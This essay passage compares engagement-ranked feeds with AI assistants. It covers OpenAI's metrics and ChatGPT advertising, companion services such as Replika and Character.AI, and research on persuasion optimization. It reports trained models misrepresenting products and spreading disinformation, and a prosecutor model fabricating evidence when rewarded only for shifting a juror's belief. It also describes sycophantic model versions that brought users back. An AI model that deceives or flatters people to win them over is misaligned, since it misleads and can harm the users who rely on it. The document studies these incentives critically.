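El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages. Twenty simulated people, each a language model playing a character with a biography, picked the message they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, which usually worked better, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons. Throughout, El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

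El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new examples. A model that had learned nothing would win half the contests. The table gives results for the second version of the training.

| Setting | Contests won by the trained model | Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen 50.5%, Llama 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
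| Elections | Qwen 53.0%, Llama 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections | As above | Populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen 57.5%, Llama 52.4% | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media | As above | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

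The usually quoted figures are relative increases, which look much larger than the absolute changes. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. In the last pair, false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. This is the only pair in which both numbers come from the same model trained the same way. In the election pair, the 4.9% gain was Llama's and the 22.3% rise was Qwen's, though Llama's own rise was slightly larger, at 26.2%.

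Simulated audiences are a weakness, and El and Zou checked part of the result with real people. Of 925 choices between product descriptions, 520 (56.2%) favored the trained Llama model, almost exactly its win rate in the simulation, so the persuasion carried over to humans, at least for sales. But El and Zou didn't train on human feedback, and they point out that real people can use outside knowledge to reject a fabricated claim. Simulated buyers also never receive the product. A shop that sells a hard plastic case as silicone gets returns and bad reviews, and a model trained on those would learn something different.

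The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city), sales misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. On social media, disinformation fell in three of four cases. The evidence is stronger for misrepresentation and populism than for the disinformation figure in the paper's abstract.

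In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) later found a larger effect and tried to fix it. Using records of old London criminal trials, they had one model play a prosecutor trying to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so anything else it presented as evidence was a fabrication. After training that rewarded only changes in the juror's belief, the prosecutor's fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six when the juror was hard to persuade. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion.

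Wei and colleagues then told the model which tactics were acceptable, trained it on a few honest examples and penalized dishonest tactics. Combining these measures left the model much more persuasive at a given level of honesty than any of them did alone, though the trade-off remained difficult. The result supports both sides of the argument about assistants, because the model was dishonest without anyone asking it to be, and a developer can reduce that dishonesty by accepting some loss of persuasiveness.

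In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose content to post in a simulated market. Telling them that their economic survival was at stake raised the share of harmful choices by 14.8 percentage points on average. Agents that behaved ethically earned more, so the models had misjudged what would be profitable. Such an agent serves its operator badly, and a company running one would want to correct it out of self-interest.

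### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and it expects people who find ChatGPT useful to subscribe. But it also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly.

The promise about time rules out less than it seems to, since Instagram also accepts losses of viewing time and judges most new ranking terms on visits. A return visit is better evidence of usefulness for an assistant than for a feed, because someone who comes back with a second set of lab results probably found the first explanation helpful. But the A/B test of HH showed that flattery can also bring people back.

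OpenAI kept GPT-5, a safer model, as the default even though it appealed less to some users. GPT-5 validated people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Facebook, in contrast, had dropped its strong demotion of bad posts when visits fell.

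In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen." A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "quirky." The memo is good evidence of the pressure on the company, but it doesn't show that OpenAI weakened any protection to reach the goal. An update that month was meant to make the model better at recognizing distress.

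### Advertising in ChatGPT

According to the trade publication PPC Land, OpenAI paused its advertising work in December 2025 to focus on other things. It began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and later hired a former Meta advertising executive to lead the business. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

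OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads don't influence answers, advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." During the first tests, the company kept ads away from users it believed were under 18 and from topics such as health and politics. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) confirms that ads appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

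The system that chooses ChatGPT's ads has much in common with a feed. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several conversation turns, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ads. A feed has to infer from clicks that someone may be planning a move, whereas ChatGPT's users often state their plans, budget and worries.

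In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A long conversation is worth little to these advertisers unless it leads to a sale. OpenAI therefore has less reason to prolong conversations than a company that sells attention by the minute, but it does have a reason to steer them toward shopping.

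For now, subscriptions also bring in much more per person. In August 2026 ads were bringing in $1 billion a year from a service with more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar a year per user. The cheapest paid plan cost $8 a month in the United States at the start of the year, so one subscriber brought in about as much as ads did from a hundred average users. That could change as the advertising business grows, especially if few free users ever subscribe.

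Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI the week ads began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she wrote that she expected the first ads to follow the rules but feared that later ones wouldn't, because OpenAI was building a business with strong incentives to override the rules. Facebook had once promised its users a vote on policy changes, then dropped the practice. People had also told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, believing it had no ulterior motive. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the promise about time spent would be the hardest to keep.

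Hitzig made this forecast in the first weeks of the business and gave no example of an ad changing an answer. The remedies Hitzig proposed don't depend on the forecast being right. Businesses that use AI to replace paid work could subsidize free access for everyone else. An independent board with binding authority could decide which conversations advertisers may use for targeting. A cooperative could hold users' data under a legal duty to act for them. Each remedy would make it harder for OpenAI to change its rules alone.

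### Companion services

The incentive to keep people talking is strongest for companion services, which sell conversation. An early one, Replika, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many users fell in love with their chatbots, and when Replika began charging for erotic messages, some wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said some of the later harm to ChatGPT users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

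OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied dependence in the fall of 2024. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it every day for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who saw the AI as a friend were also more likely to report bad effects, according to the MIT Media Lab, which warns that these are correlations. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more.

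One idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous, and that the company didn't act on the suggestion until months later. ChatGPT began showing such reminders in August 2025. The objection was reasonable, but a break reminder barely inconveniences users, so the company hardly needed strong evidence to try one.

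OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, despite angry protests from some of the people who still used it every day. These daily users made up about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, which Fortune (2026) estimated at 100,000 people. OpenAI was therefore willing to disappoint its most attached users, at least when there were so few of them. We can't tell from the protests alone whether the model was good for those people. Offering them the time limits that economists gave phone users would be more informative.

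Character.AI, which lets people chat with customizable characters, had the worst legal trouble. Several families sued, at least one after a teenager's suicide. In October 2025 the company said it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then bar them from it entirely, citing pressure from regulators as one reason, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Fortune (2026) noted that similar suits against OpenAI were continuing. That month Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

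Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of Character.AI's assets. The court scheduled an auction for December 1 and a sale hearing for December 3 and 4.

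The lawsuits and the loss of teenage users probably hurt the company, but a service can also fail because it costs too much to run, whether or not it harms its customers. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't necessarily show that the market punished a harmful product. Bankruptcy also limits how well lawsuits deter harm, because a start-up that has already spent its investors' money has much less to lose than a company like Meta, which can pay a $17 billion settlement.

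### Feeds and assistants compared

| Feature | Engagement-ranked feeds | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Signals of approval | Likes, comments, shares and visits | Thumbs-up ratings, preferred answers and return visits |
| How a session starts | The user opens the app and the software picks posts | The user usually asks for something specific |
| Who pays | Mostly advertisers | Subscribers, businesses and, at OpenAI, advertisers |
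| How a company limits harm | Removes posts or ranks them lower | Can also train the model to refuse or disagree |
| Published aims | X has published ranking code, but most platforms keep theirs private | OpenAI publishes a description of intended behavior |
| How harm came to light | Mostly through leaks and lawsuits, years later | Users noticed flattery within days, but the crises took months to emerge |

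People who expect assistants to repeat the history of feeds have arguments beyond the shared metrics. An assistant can write the reply that one person will find most agreeable at that moment, whereas a feed can only promote what somebody has already posted. Nobody else sees the reply, so no journalist or rival can object to it. OpenAI also had much better warning than Facebook did. It had written guidance against sycophancy, and its own testers had noticed a problem, but it still released HH because users came back. If a company that worried about sycophancy in advance chose the version with better numbers, a less careful competitor probably will too.

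There are reasons to think AI assistants won't repeat the pattern of engagement-optimizing feeds. Someone who wants working software or a correct tax return will eventually find out if the assistant got it wrong, and can cancel. This gives the developer a signal about quality that feeds never had, and the developer earns money from people who are satisfied enough to pay. Training can also change the assistant's conduct directly, as GPT-5 and the penalties of Wei and colleagues show. Developers can also refuse some uses. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though OpenAI has no similar rule for sales or social media. Published aims help too, because users could compare the April update with OpenAI's own standard.

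These advantages are weakest where people use an assistant for company or reassurance. For months, the Model Spec discouraged flattery but no required test measured it. Subscription revenue doesn't distinguish satisfied customers from dependent ones, since both renew. The feed's conditions are therefore much more clearly present in companion services and personal conversations with ChatGPT than in office work. Someone who asks an assistant every night whether their family has turned against them may never learn that it was wrong, whereas a programmer finds out when the program crashes.
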